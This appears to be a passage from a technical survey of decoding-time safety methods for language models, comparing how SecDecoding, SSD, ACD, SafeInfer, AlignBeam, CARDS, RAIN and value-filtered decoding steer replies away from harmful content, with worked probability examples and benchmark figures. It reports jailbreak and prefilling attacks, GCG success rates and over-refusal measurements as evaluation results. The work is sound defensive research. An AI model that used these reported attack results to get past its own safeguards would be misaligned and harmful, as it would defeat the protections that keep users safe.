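Fine-tuning made the small expert less likely to write "Sure", but adding the resulting logit shift makes the base model more likely to write it. This happens because fine-tuning moved the expert's refusals from "I" to "Sorry", which the base model almost never uses. At a strength of 2, "Sorry" would be the most likely token, at 55%, so SecDecoding's very high strength offers some protection against this problem.

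This problem seems rare in practice. When a Llama pair steered the Qwen2 models, using a rough conversion between vocabularies, average compliance across the seven attacks was about 3% on the 7B model and 5% on the 72B model, compared with 1% and 8% for the matching Qwen pair.

The small expert can also draft tokens for speculative decoding. This made SecDecoding 1.5 times as fast as undefended Qwen2-72B and as fast as undefended Llama3-70B, though the undefended models ran without a draft model. As printed, the drafting algorithm adds the shift to probabilities instead of logits, so the fast version may not follow the same rule as the main formula.

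### When the helper is less capable

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, or SSD, mixes the base model with a single small expert, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, so nothing cancels the expert's lack of skill. Wang, Zhu and Cheng first tried using TinyLlama in SafeDecoding's formula. A high $\alpha$ badly damaged Llama 2 13B's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a low $\alpha$ gave too little protection against prefilling. They concluded that one rule was not enough and built a decoder that switches between two.

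1. TinyLlama drafts several tokens, as in speculative decoding, but the decoder checks them against a mix of the two models' probabilities.
2. After every few tokens, the decoder computes the match ratio, the share of tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the mix accepted.
3. While the ratio is high, the decoder considers only tokens that both models rank highly, unless that would exclude all of the base model's top few. When the ratio is low, it considers tokens that either model ranks highly and gives TinyLlama more weight.

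The mix uses SafeDecoding's formula. For the Llama 2 models, $\alpha$ is 0.3 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, so TinyLlama's share of the mix rises from 30% to 80%. For Vicuna, the second $\alpha$ is 2, so the formula becomes $2P' - P$ and subtracts the base model's probability for each token. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes SSD as adjusting log-probabilities, but SSD's formula adjusts probabilities. The difference matters when the base model gives a refusal a probability near zero. If TinyLlama gives "I" a probability of 0.9, an 80% share gives it at least 0.72 in the mix regardless of the base model's probability, whereas a logit shift would start from that near-zero probability.

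The match ratio relies on both models answering harmless requests and only the base model complying with jailbreaks. But the models can also disagree because a question is hard, and the second rule then bases the choice of token mostly on the weaker model. The GSM8K scores suggest that this sometimes happens. Llama 2 13B fell from 32.3 to 26.5 with SSD but only to 31.5 with SafeDecoding, whose expert was as large as the base model. However, Wang, Zhu and Cheng scored these answers by word overlap, which is a crude way to grade mathematics.

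SSD protected against prefilling. It cut Llama 2 7B's compliance from 33.0% to 3.6% with ten prefilled tokens, and from 34.6% to 9.7% with forty. According to the judge model, false refusals on XSTest rose only slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8%. On Vicuna, SSD was slightly weaker than SafeDecoding against three other jailbreaks, which the researchers suspect is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

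### The same model in both roles

Another way to avoid a gap in skill is to use one model twice. In Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, or ACD, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, run the base model under two opposed prompts. Both are soft prompts, sequences of vectors that training adjusts directly in place of words. The training data are 600 replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. One prompt learns to produce refusals of the harmful instructions, the other learns to produce compliance, and both learn to keep ordinary answers to the harmless ones. The decoder then computes

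$$z = z_S - \alpha z_A = (1-\alpha)\,z_S + \alpha\,(z_S - z_A)$$

where $z_S$ and $z_A$ are the logits under the safe and the adversarial prompt. The second form exposes a side effect that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. If both prompts give the same logits, as they ideally would on a harmless request, the last term disappears but the factor $1-\alpha$ stays. That is equivalent to dividing by a temperature of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 at the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.5. Under sampling, ACD therefore makes harmless replies more random even when the two runs agree completely. Greedy decoding avoids the problem, and so does the DExperts formula, which leaves the base model's logits at full size.

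Across seven models and five sets of 100 harmful requests, ACD raised the average share of harmless replies from 71% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92%. Instructive Decoding, which contrasts untuned prompts, reached 85%. ACD's gain was largest for models without safety training, such as an uncensored Llama 2, which rose from 50% to 92%. On 100 general instructions, quality held steady for two of three models, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. The paper doesn't report a false refusal rate on prompts like XSTest's, so it is unclear how much the safe prompt increases unnecessary refusals.

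Most of the safety may come from the safe prompt. On uncensored Llama 3, replacing the adversarial prompt with no prompt gave 97% to 98% harmless replies, compared with 98% to 100% for the full method. Replacing the safe prompt with no prompt gave 10% to 23%. Without the safe prompt, both runs came from a model that tends to comply, so their difference contained little about safety.

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately harmful second model, made by fine-tuning a model of the same architecture as the base model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. A combined distribution $C$ takes the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. The final score is $P - 0.99\,C$, where $P$ is the base model's probability. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the harmful model gives them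 0.9 and 0.1. Then $C$ is 0.69 and 0.31, and the scores are −0.09 and 0.10, so "Sorry" scores higher. If the two models assign the same probabilities, every score shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same.

SafeInfer also adds a safety vector to the hidden state. Combined with the decoding step, this cut Llama 2's compliance on AdvBench from 20% to 2.7%, but the decoding step alone cut it to 1.9%. False refusals on XSTest rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%. Banerjee and colleagues report 80.3% for SafeDecoding, though their definition of the measure confuses refusal with compliance. On Mistral, SafeInfer lowered compliance on their own HarmEval benchmark only from 35% to 29%, even though the harmful model was trained on questions from that benchmark.

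### Borrowing refusals from another model family

Fine-tuning a model for medicine or finance can weaken its safety training. The most suitable safe model may come from another family and split text into different tokens. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) translates between the two vocabularies. It takes the safe model's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text, and encodes that text with the fine-tuned model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, the decoder averages the two models' probabilities for it. Otherwise it drops the token. It drops about 12% of tokens when the models come from different families.

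The decoder starts a reply from each of the three best first tokens and extends each reply by five more mixed tokens. The base model then finishes all three alone, and a small judge model picks the safest. Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as both anchor and judge. The table gives the share of requests for which a phrase search detected a refusal by Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard and JBB-Benign contain harmless requests that sound risky.

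| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Forced refusal opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard on the reply | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

AlignBeam restores most refusals, but so does the far simpler method of starting every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because". Compared with that baseline, AlignBeam does a few points better on harmless requests, but its refusal rate on harmful ones is a few points lower. Chawla and colleagues also report that over-refusal on XSTest rises from 5.6% to 40.0%. They ran all 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe, so if these figures cover the full set, a model that refused all the unsafe prompts and no others would score 44%.

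Task accuracy fell by only 0.4 points each on GSM8K and MedQA, a medical exam. These runs used a single reply and a more permissive anchor prompt, so they don't measure how much the settings in the table reduce quality. The medical model's MedQA accuracy also started at 13.1%, worse than guessing among four or five options, so it had little room to fall.

Chawla and colleagues varied the anchor, which tests what happens when it differs in more than safety. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the base model, a 7-billion-parameter anchor led to refusals of 95% of HarmBench prompts and 41% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor, the rates were 71% and 63%. The weaker anchor led to fewer refusals of harmful prompts and more refusals of harmless ones, so its lower capability made refusals less accurate. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to calibration and not size, but the two anchors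 differ in both.

With an anchor that had no safety training, the model still refused 69% of AdvBench prompts. That this anchor already refuses many harmful prompts is a more likely explanation than the search over three replies, which Chawla and colleagues credit. The comparable Qwen3-8B-Base refused 92% of AdvBench with no defence, while the search without any further mixed tokens had reached only 30%.

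Refusal style mainly affected the measurement. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor, the phrase search found refusals on 7% of AdvBench, while a judge model rated 99.6% of the replies safe. The opposite error occurred with DeepSeek-Math, which began with a refusal but gave the harmful answer after the six mixed tokens. Mixing 20 tokens reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

The anchor also has to be safer than the model it steers. Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, using WildJailbreak, a set of longer and more elaborate jailbreaks. The share of safe replies fell from 62% to 52%, and from 81% to 63% for a version of the model fine-tuned on wealth-management data. The 3-billion-parameter anchor probably detected the harm in these prompts less often than the larger model, so averaging the two pulled the larger model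 towards the anchor's mistakes.

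## Token-by-token choices and the safety of the whole reply

Almost every rule described so far picks one token at a time and never goes back to it. The usual justification is that if the decoder chooses every token safely, the finished reply will be safe. That claim rests on three premises:

1. The scorer is right about each token it passes.
2. A reply made entirely of passing tokens is safe.
3. Some candidate passes at every step.

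Which premise fails depends on the test each token must pass. Suppose a token passes if the text up to and including it is harmless. The check on the last token then covers the whole reply, so premise 2 holds automatically. Premise 3 can still fail, because harmless text can lead to a point where every likely next token would make it harmful.

Suppose instead that a token passes if, once it is added, the safety value $V$, the chance that the base model would finish the reply safely, is at least some threshold $c$. A finished reply has a value of 1 or 0, so any reply that passes its last check is safe, even if $c$ is low. Premise 3 also needs almost no further assumption, because at least one token in the vocabulary always keeps the value level or raises it. If the values are exact and the decoder can choose from the whole vocabulary, it can get stuck only at the first token, on a prompt whose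 starting value is below $c$.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a weaker result about such a filter, that the steered decoder's chance of a safe ending never falls below $c$. They assume that some token passes the filter at every point the decoder can reach. With exact values, that assumption already implies that every finished reply is safe. In practice the values are estimates and the candidate list is short, so premises 1 and 3 can fail at any step, and a long reply has many steps. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of letting through a token that made harm unavoidable, 95% of 300-token replies would contain such a token.

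### Why exact values give the right replies

FUDGE's rule multiplies each token's probability by the value after it over the value before it. Across a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens the intermediate values cancel, so the probability of the whole reply is

$$q(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{V_T}{V_0}$$

The decoder gives an unsafe reply ($V_T = 0$) probability zero and a safe reply ($V_T = 1$) probability $\pi(y \mid x)/V_0$. Since $V_0$ is the base model's total probability of writing a safe reply, this is the base model's distribution conditioned on the reply being safe. Among decoders that always produce safe replies, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, $-\log V_0$.

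This result holds only with exact values at every prefix, a complete vocabulary and this particular rule. Other ways of using $V$ leave factors that don't cancel.

### A two-step tree

Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the base model starts with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. A second choice finishes the reply. Replies that start with "Sorry" always end safely, but only a quarter of those that start with "Sure" do, perhaps by giving advice on getting into one's own car.

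The safety value is 0.25 after "Sure" and 1 after "Sorry", so $V_0$ is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. FUDGE's rule gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 × 0.25/0.4 = 0.5. The table compares this rule with a scorer that detects harm perfectly, but only at the second choice.

| Whole reply | Base model | Exact values | Scorer that sees harm late |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", safe ending | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
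| "Sure", harmful ending | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry", safe ending | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Both decoders always produce safe replies here, but the late scorer changes the model's output distribution more. It does not penalize "Sure", so the decoder then has to force an ending that the model would have chosen only a quarter of the time. The KL divergence from the original model is 1.11, compared with 0.92 when the decoder uses exact values. Forced endings may read oddly, and the Root Defence Strategies reply that began "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable" seems to be an example.

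Even a decoder with perfect foresight can choose tokens poorly if it uses the wrong rule. The exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, writes "Sure" only 9% of the time at $\lambda = 5$. Its KL divergence is 1.31, and 0.2% of its replies are still harmful, so on this tree FUDGE's rule is both safer and closer to the base model. The tilt gives the best trade-off at a single step, but it overestimates the benefit of avoiding "Sure" because it ignores the decoder's chance to steer to safety at the second choice.

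A short candidate list can make a decoder with a late scorer less safe than the base model. Suppose the harmful endings after "Sure" begin with two words that have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, while the safe endings are spread over dozens of rarer words. A decoder that considers only two candidates finds nothing safe and, if it has to continue, writes a harmful reply 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the base model sampling from its full vocabulary. The decoder can't go back and replace "Sure" because ordinary generation fixes each token once it is written, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAIN*.

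### Choosing between blocks

One remedy is to score more text before choosing. The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding does this by sampling $K$ blocks of $M$ tokens and keeping the one with the best score. In the tree, a block of two tokens covers the whole reply. With four sampled blocks, at least one is safe 87% of the time, and the safe ones start with "Sure" and "Sorry" equally often, which is the correct proportion.

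The extreme case is best-of-$K$, which draws $K$ finished replies and keeps the best. Mudgal and colleagues compared the two with a deliberately simple reward, the length of the reply, so that noise in the reward itself couldn't blur the result. Six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 finished replies. For a reply of $L$ tokens, their upper bound on the divergence is

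$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

Three blocks with $K = 6$ give a bound of 2.88, and one choice among 50 replies gives 2.93. Choosing by block requires less sampling because six options at each of three points allow 216 different paths.

To test steering toward helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues measured how often a larger model preferred the steered reply to the base model's. Steering in blocks did far better than steering one token at a time, but its replies won less often than those from best-of-$K$ at the same KL divergence. They stopped at 32-token blocks because longer ones would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-$K$. The scorer also worked on a larger base model it had not been trained for. When the base model was already tuned with DPO, steering with eight candidates per block did about as well as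 steering with 32 on a model without that tuning, at a KL divergence of about 5.

Choosing the text with the highest score favors text whose score is an overestimate as well as text that is good. In the length experiment, a scorer trained directly on the outcomes of sampled replies made noisier predictions than one trained to agree with its own next-step averages, and it was much worse at choosing blocks. Mudgal and colleagues suspect the noise was the reason. They also saw inconsistent results on safety and urged "extreme caution". Their win rates combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so these rates don't show how often the system produced a harmful reply.

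### CARDS and where to cut

Fixed-length blocks can end mid-thought, and a reward model trained on finished replies may score such fragments inaccurately. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which splits the text where the base model's uncertainty about the next token is high. CARDS measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. High entropy tends to mark the start of a new phrase, so CARDS ends the segment just before that point, or after a limit such as 32 tokens.

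The decoder then accepts the segment with a probability that depends on its reward $r$, a threshold $\tau$ and a tolerance $\beta$:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}\right)$$

A segment that reaches the threshold always passes, and one that falls short by $\beta$ passes 37% of the time. After a rejection, the base model samples a new segment. The threshold rises as the reply grows, because longer prefixes have higher rewards on average.

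Li, Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a Llama 7B model and a Mistral 7B model. The calls and times below are for the Llama model, given as calls per reply and minutes per 100 replies. Compliance is the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful reply.

| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes | Compliance, Llama | Compliance, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | not reported | 0 | not reported | 100% | 71% |
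| Best of 20 replies | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 95% | 67% |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 | 96% | 67% |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 93% | 63% |

CARDS took about a third as long as the other two steering methods, but it still discarded most of the tokens it generated. ARGS's 128 calls imply replies of 128 tokens, so CARDS generated about 6.5 tokens for each one it kept.

The safety gain is small. On Mistral, the average reward on HH-RLHF prompts rose from 5.05 to 12.49, but compliance with AdvBench requests fell by only eight percentage points. The reward model that steered the replies also produced those rewards, and it was trained on preferences about helpfulness as well as harm. Redrawing is also limited because it selects among continuations that the base model already writes. A model that complied with every request under standard sampling may write almost no safe continuations.

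CARDS also lacks the exact cancellation of FUDGE's rule. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the reward of a well-cut prefix approximates the average reward of the finished replies that could follow. To sample whole replies in the right proportions, $e^{r/\beta}$ at each cut would have to equal the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies. The two conditions roughly agree when the possible endings have similar rewards, and differ most when one ending is safe and another is dangerous.

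### Fixed blocks again

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) return to fixed blocks of 15 or 30 tokens in *STARS*. They argue that a model can be confidently wrong, and that an entropy rule may then let a long harmful passage run before checking it. Segments of varying length also waste computing time when a server handles many requests together, because every request has to wait for the longest segment.

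GPT-4o judged steered replies from several methods against unsteered replies on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. On Llama 7B, the steered reply won or tied 64.5% of the time with CARDS, 60.2% with STARS, 55.0% with RAIN and 54.8% with ARGS. On Mistral 7B, the rate was 69.8% with CARDS and 64.5% with STARS.

| Method | Win rate | Tokens discarded per rejection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 50.0% | none | 210.0 |
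| CARDS | 51.5% | 45.2 | 120.5 |
| STARS, 15-token blocks | 51.2% | 15.0 | 185.0 |
| STARS, 30-token blocks | 50.8% | 30.0 | 195.0 |

The two sets of win rates don't agree, and Quamar and colleagues don't explain why. If the efficiency test also used 300 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of nearly three points, so none of the three steered results in that test can be distinguished from standard sampling. The speeds also show that STARS can't have been selecting very strongly with 15-token blocks. It kept 185 tokens a second, while standard sampling wrote 210, so it can have discarded at most about one token in eight.

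The comparison may also be unfair to CARDS, which won or tied over 90% of the time in its own paper's tests. CARDS discarded an average of 45 tokens per rejection, more than the 32-token limit that Li, Wang and colleagues suggest, so Quamar and colleagues probably ran it with a higher limit or none. Equal blocks are still plausibly faster, and Li, Wang and colleagues themselves list batching as an unsolved problem. Neither test in *STARS* measured compliance with harmful requests.

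Any method that redraws a block needs a rule for when to stop. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of decoder, describes the usual rule, which is to accept the best candidate found after a set number of attempts. In the tree, a decoder that has chosen "Sure" and gets five attempts at the ending finds no safe one 24% of the time, and under this rule it would then write a harmful ending.

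### Carrying several replies forward

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps $K$ partial replies at once, so it can abandon one that starts badly. At each step it extends every partial reply by one token, gives each a weight, and draws a new set of $K$ in proportion to the weights. Replies with high weights may be copied several times, and those with low weights disappear.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, add a learned scorer $\psi$, which they call a twist function. Its ideal value for a prefix is the expected verdict on the finished reply if the base model continues, so for a safe-or-unsafe verdict it is $V$. If the decoder picks tokens in proportion to $\pi \times \psi$, the weight at each step before the last is

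$$w = \frac{\sum_v \pi(v \mid \text{prefix})\,\psi(\text{prefix}, v)}{\psi(\text{prefix})}$$

When the values are exact, the averaging property keeps the weight at 1. When the scorer has been too optimistic, the weight falls below 1, which corrects the late scorer's error in the two-step tree. Of ten partial replies, about eight begin with "Sure". At the second choice, the scorer rates only a quarter of their continuations as safe, so each of the eight gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 2. The two that begin with "Sorry" each get a weight of 1, also for a total of 2. Drawing replies in proportion to these weights restores the even split between "Sure" and "Sorry" that the single-reply decoder did not produce. AlignBeam also carries several replies forward, but it does not weight them and picks the one its judge rates safest.

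The correction improves as $K$ grows and vanishes at $K = 1$, because there is only one option. It also fails if a wrong early score eliminates every copy of a good opening. Zhao and colleagues designed their training method partly to prevent this, by fitting the scorer separately at each length to the prefixes of the target replies.

In one test of the method, a 33-million-parameter story model had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such rare bad outputs helps reveal a model's faults, but plain sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. When the base model alone proposed the tokens, weighting and redrawing partial replies came close to the correct distribution, but only with many partial replies. When the scorer also influenced the tokens, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer partial replies, and redrawing them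 made no visible difference. If a good scorer helps choose the tokens, there seems to be little left for the weights to correct.

The scorer's training method also mattered. On a softer version of the toxicity task, sampling one reply at a time with Zhao and colleagues' scorer gave a KL divergence of 1.11 from the target, compared with 3.24 for a scorer trained by FUDGE's method. Reversing the target would steer away from toxic text, but Zhao and colleagues tested no chat model and no harmful requests. Keeping $K$ replies in progress also takes roughly $K$ times the computation for generation, and it makes streaming awkward because the decoder may abandon an opening that the user has already read.

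### Looking ahead and stepping back

RAIN lets the model explore continuations and return before it commits. It has an inner loop, which searches, and an outer loop, which writes.

1. From the text so far, the base model draws several short continuations.
2. The search follows one of them, favouring continuations that have scored well, that the model finds likely, or that it has rarely visited.
3. The base model judges the resulting text as harmful (−1) or harmless (+1). RAIN asks twice with the answer labels swapped and averages the results.
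4. The score updates the average for every piece of text on that path and, to a lesser degree, for alternatives with similar meanings.
5. The search returns to the starting point and repeats until the most-visited continuation has a high enough average or the search reaches its limit.
6. The outer loop adds the most-visited continuation to the reply.

In the tree, repeated searches would give "Sure" an average of about −0.5 and "Sorry" an average of 1, so RAIN would nearly always write "Sorry". This avoids the dead end, but RAIN isn't designed to reproduce the base model's mix of safe replies. It also can't remove text once the outer loop has added it, because it backtracks only within the search. If the search reaches its limit without finding a good continuation, RAIN still writes the most-visited one.

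Li, Wei and colleagues tested RAIN on the HH-RLHF questions, with GPT-4 as judge. RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless replies from 82.2% to 97.0%, while helpfulness held steady. Drawing 500 finished replies and letting the model choose one reached only 88.1%. On LLaMA 7B, the share was 69.3% with RAIN and 64.4% with standard sampling. These percentages are consistent with a test of 202 questions, in which case the 7B gain would be ten replies.

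The difference between the models probably comes from how well each one judges harmfulness. LLaMA 7B was right about whether a reply was harmful 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while LLaMA 30B was right 81% of the time. When the judge is poor, searching further ahead mostly adds more unreliable judgments. This also limits what the comparison by Quamar and colleagues can establish about RAIN, since both of their base models had 7 billion parameters.

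RAIN took about four times as long as standard sampling on the three largest models. It reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to a request, from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B and from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. GCG had optimised those strings against ordinary decoding, and Li, Wei and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who adapts to RAIN.

### Starting over or stopping

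How far a decoder backtracks affects which replies it produces. If it returns only to the second choice in the tree and redraws until the ending is safe, 80% of its replies still begin with "Sure", the same distortion as with the late scorer. If it discards the whole reply and starts again, it produces the correct even split without any forecast, because it evaluates only finished text. Restarting takes 2.5 attempts on average here, but would take 100 for a prompt that the base model answers safely 1% of the time. The decoder also needs a fallback in case it runs out of attempts.

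Stopping a harmful reply takes less computation than steering it token by token. The base model writes normally, and a monitor ends the reply when it detects harm. In the tree, the 40% of replies that would have ended safely come through unchanged and in their original proportions. The other 60% are cut off, so the user gets no useful answer. This method needs no candidate list, so it can't reach a dead end. But if the text appears on screen as the model writes it, the user may see harmful text before the monitor detects it.

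## Limiting changes to replies that were already safe

Most steering rules alter safe replies as well as harmful ones, whereas simply stopping harmful replies leaves safe ones unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to steer harmful replies while limiting how often it changes safe ones.

"Choosing Tokens by Harmfulness Score" calls a change an unnecessary intervention if the base model's own reply would have been safe without it. The test is to have the base model write a reply and a judge mark whether it is safe. If the reply is safe but the decoder would have rejected any of its tokens, the intervention would have been unnecessary. The rate of unnecessary interventions is the share of the base model's safe replies that contain at least one token the decoder would have rejected.

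Changing a reply that was already safe has no safety benefit. It can still make a recipe wrong or an explanation clumsy, and a scorer trained only on safety can't detect those problems. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to intervening at every step for a similar reason, arguing that it takes a lot of computation, risks pulling the text too far from the model's own distribution, and isn't needed.

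### Keeping the tokens above a threshold

The filter removes every token that would bring the safety value $V$ below a threshold $c$, then rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_c(v) = \frac{\pi(v)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(v)\ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for tokens that pass and 0 for the others, and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass. This distribution is the closest to the base model among all distributions that give the removed tokens zero probability, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/Z_c)$.

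In the car-theft example with safety values of 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, three thresholds give the following results.

| Threshold | "to" | "by" | "not" | "illegal" | Average value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

At $c = 0.25$ the filter reaches the same average value as an exponential tilt with $\lambda = 2$, but with four times the KL divergence. The filter is therefore more disruptive when a step needs steering. Its advantage is that it can leave the probabilities unchanged when a step doesn't need steering. For the soup recipe, every candidate had a value of at least 0.99, so any threshold up to 0.99 has no effect.

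With exact values, the filter can't lower the chance of a safe reply. The current value is the average of the values one token later, and dropping the lowest values from an average can only raise it. The same argument applies at every later step. With exact values and a full vocabulary, even a low $c$ makes every finished reply safe. The trade-off Einbinder and colleagues describe, in which $c$ balances safety against closeness to the base model, therefore exists only because real scorers make mistakes and real decoders try a limited number of tokens.

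However, a filter with a low threshold acts late. In the two-step tree, where "Sure" has a safety value of 0.25, a filter with $c = 0.2$ allows "Sure" and then forces a safe ending, as the late scorer did. With $c = 0.3$, it bans "Sure", which gives a KL divergence of 1.61, compared with 1.11 for the late scorer and 0.92 for FUDGE's rule.

### A ceiling on needless changes

Let $p$ be the base model's chance of answering a given prompt safely, which is also the value before the first token. The proof follows the ratio

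$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

By Bayes' rule, $S_t$ is the probability of the text so far among unsafe replies divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1 and grows as the text looks more like the beginning of an unsafe reply. Among safe replies it is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality says that a gambler who starts such a game with 1 and can't go into debt ever reaches $L$ with a probability of at most $1/L$. The value $V_t$ drops below $c$ exactly when $S_t$ passes $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

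$$P(\text{the filter changes the reply} \mid \text{the reply was safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The bound applies to the whole reply, regardless of length. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt, the filter changes at most 1.2% of safe replies at $c = 0.1$ and 11% at $c = 0.5$. If $p$ and $c$ are both 0.5, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average $(1-p)/p$ over the prompts behind safe replies. Prompts that usually get safe replies count for more in that average, and with these weights it equals the base model's overall unsafe share divided by its overall safe share. An operator could therefore estimate the bound without knowing $p$ for any single prompt. A model that is safe 84% of the time has a bound of 19% at $c = 0.5$. The bound can be much higher for individual prompts. For a prompt with $p = 0.2$, it is 44% even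 at $c = 0.1$.

The two-step tree shows that the bound can be tight. Half of the safe replies begin with "Sure", which has a value of 0.25. A threshold just above 0.25 disturbs all of these replies, so the rate is 50%, which matches the bound with $p = 0.4$. At a threshold of $c = 0.2$, the filter disturbs no safe replies, so the bound of 37.5% is loose.

### Calibrating a learned scorer

A learned scorer's estimate $\hat V$ may not satisfy the averaging property. If it doesn't, $S_t$ is no longer a fair game among safe replies, and the proof fails. Long replies are most at risk, because each token is another chance for the estimate to fall below $c$ by mistake. If this happened at one token in a thousand, independently, the filter would disturb 26% of safe 300-token replies.

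Einbinder and colleagues recover a guarantee by choosing $c$ from data.

1. The base model answers held-out prompts, and the judge's safe replies form the calibration set.
2. The scorer runs over each reply, and the procedure records the lowest $\hat V$ anywhere in it. The filter would have changed that reply only if this low point is below $c$.
3. For a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ safe replies, the procedure sets $c$ as high as it can while at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor - 1$ low points lie below it.

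With 99 safe replies and a target of 5%, $c$ is the fifth-lowest of the 99 low points. A new safe reply from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its low point has a 5% chance of falling below $c$.

The general theorem comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It requires the error to move in only one direction as the setting changes, which holds here because a higher $c$ can only disturb more replies. It also requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the test example, so the threshold from any one calibration set may disturb safe replies at a rate slightly above $\alpha$. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on the safe replies among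 1,000 examples, about 860 for HH-RLHF. With that many, the true rate should usually be within two or three percentage points of $\alpha$.

The guarantee covers safe replies that this base model writes to prompts like the calibration prompts, with "safe" defined by this judge. It doesn't cover unsafe replies, so a useless scorer that returned random numbers would also meet it.

The guarantee also doesn't protect each topic separately. Suppose 90% of the safe replies in the calibration set concern ordinary subjects and the filter changes 1% of them, while the other 10% concern crime or drugs and it changes 41% of those. The overall rate is 5%, as promised. If half of the safe replies later concern crime or drugs because the service attracts different users, the rate rises to 21% with the same threshold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that practical data may violate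 the exchangeability assumption. A new system prompt or temperature would also violate it, since either affects what the base model writes.

*E-valuator* (2025) takes a related approach for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. It tests whether a verifier's scores are more likely to come from an unsuccessful run than a successful one, and it controls the false-alarm rate even though it has to estimate the ratio of those likelihoods. The paper suggests early detection of harmful runs as a future use.

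### The decoder and its scorer

The decoder doesn't compute $Z_c$. It samples:

1. Draw one token from the base model and keep it if $\hat V \ge c$.
2. If it fails, draw up to $K-1$ more and keep the first that passes.
3. If all $K$ fail, take the one with the highest $\hat V$.

The first passing draw follows the filtered distribution exactly. If no token in a reply fails, the reply is word for word what the base model would have written. The third step is a fallback that accepts a token that fails the threshold. If passing tokens hold 10% of the probability, all ten draws fail 35% of the time, and all 40 draws fail 1.5% of the time.

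The scorer is a three-layer probe on the base model's hidden state. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 replies to each, and gave every prefix the label of its finished reply. The base model wrote the replies, so these labels are unbiased.

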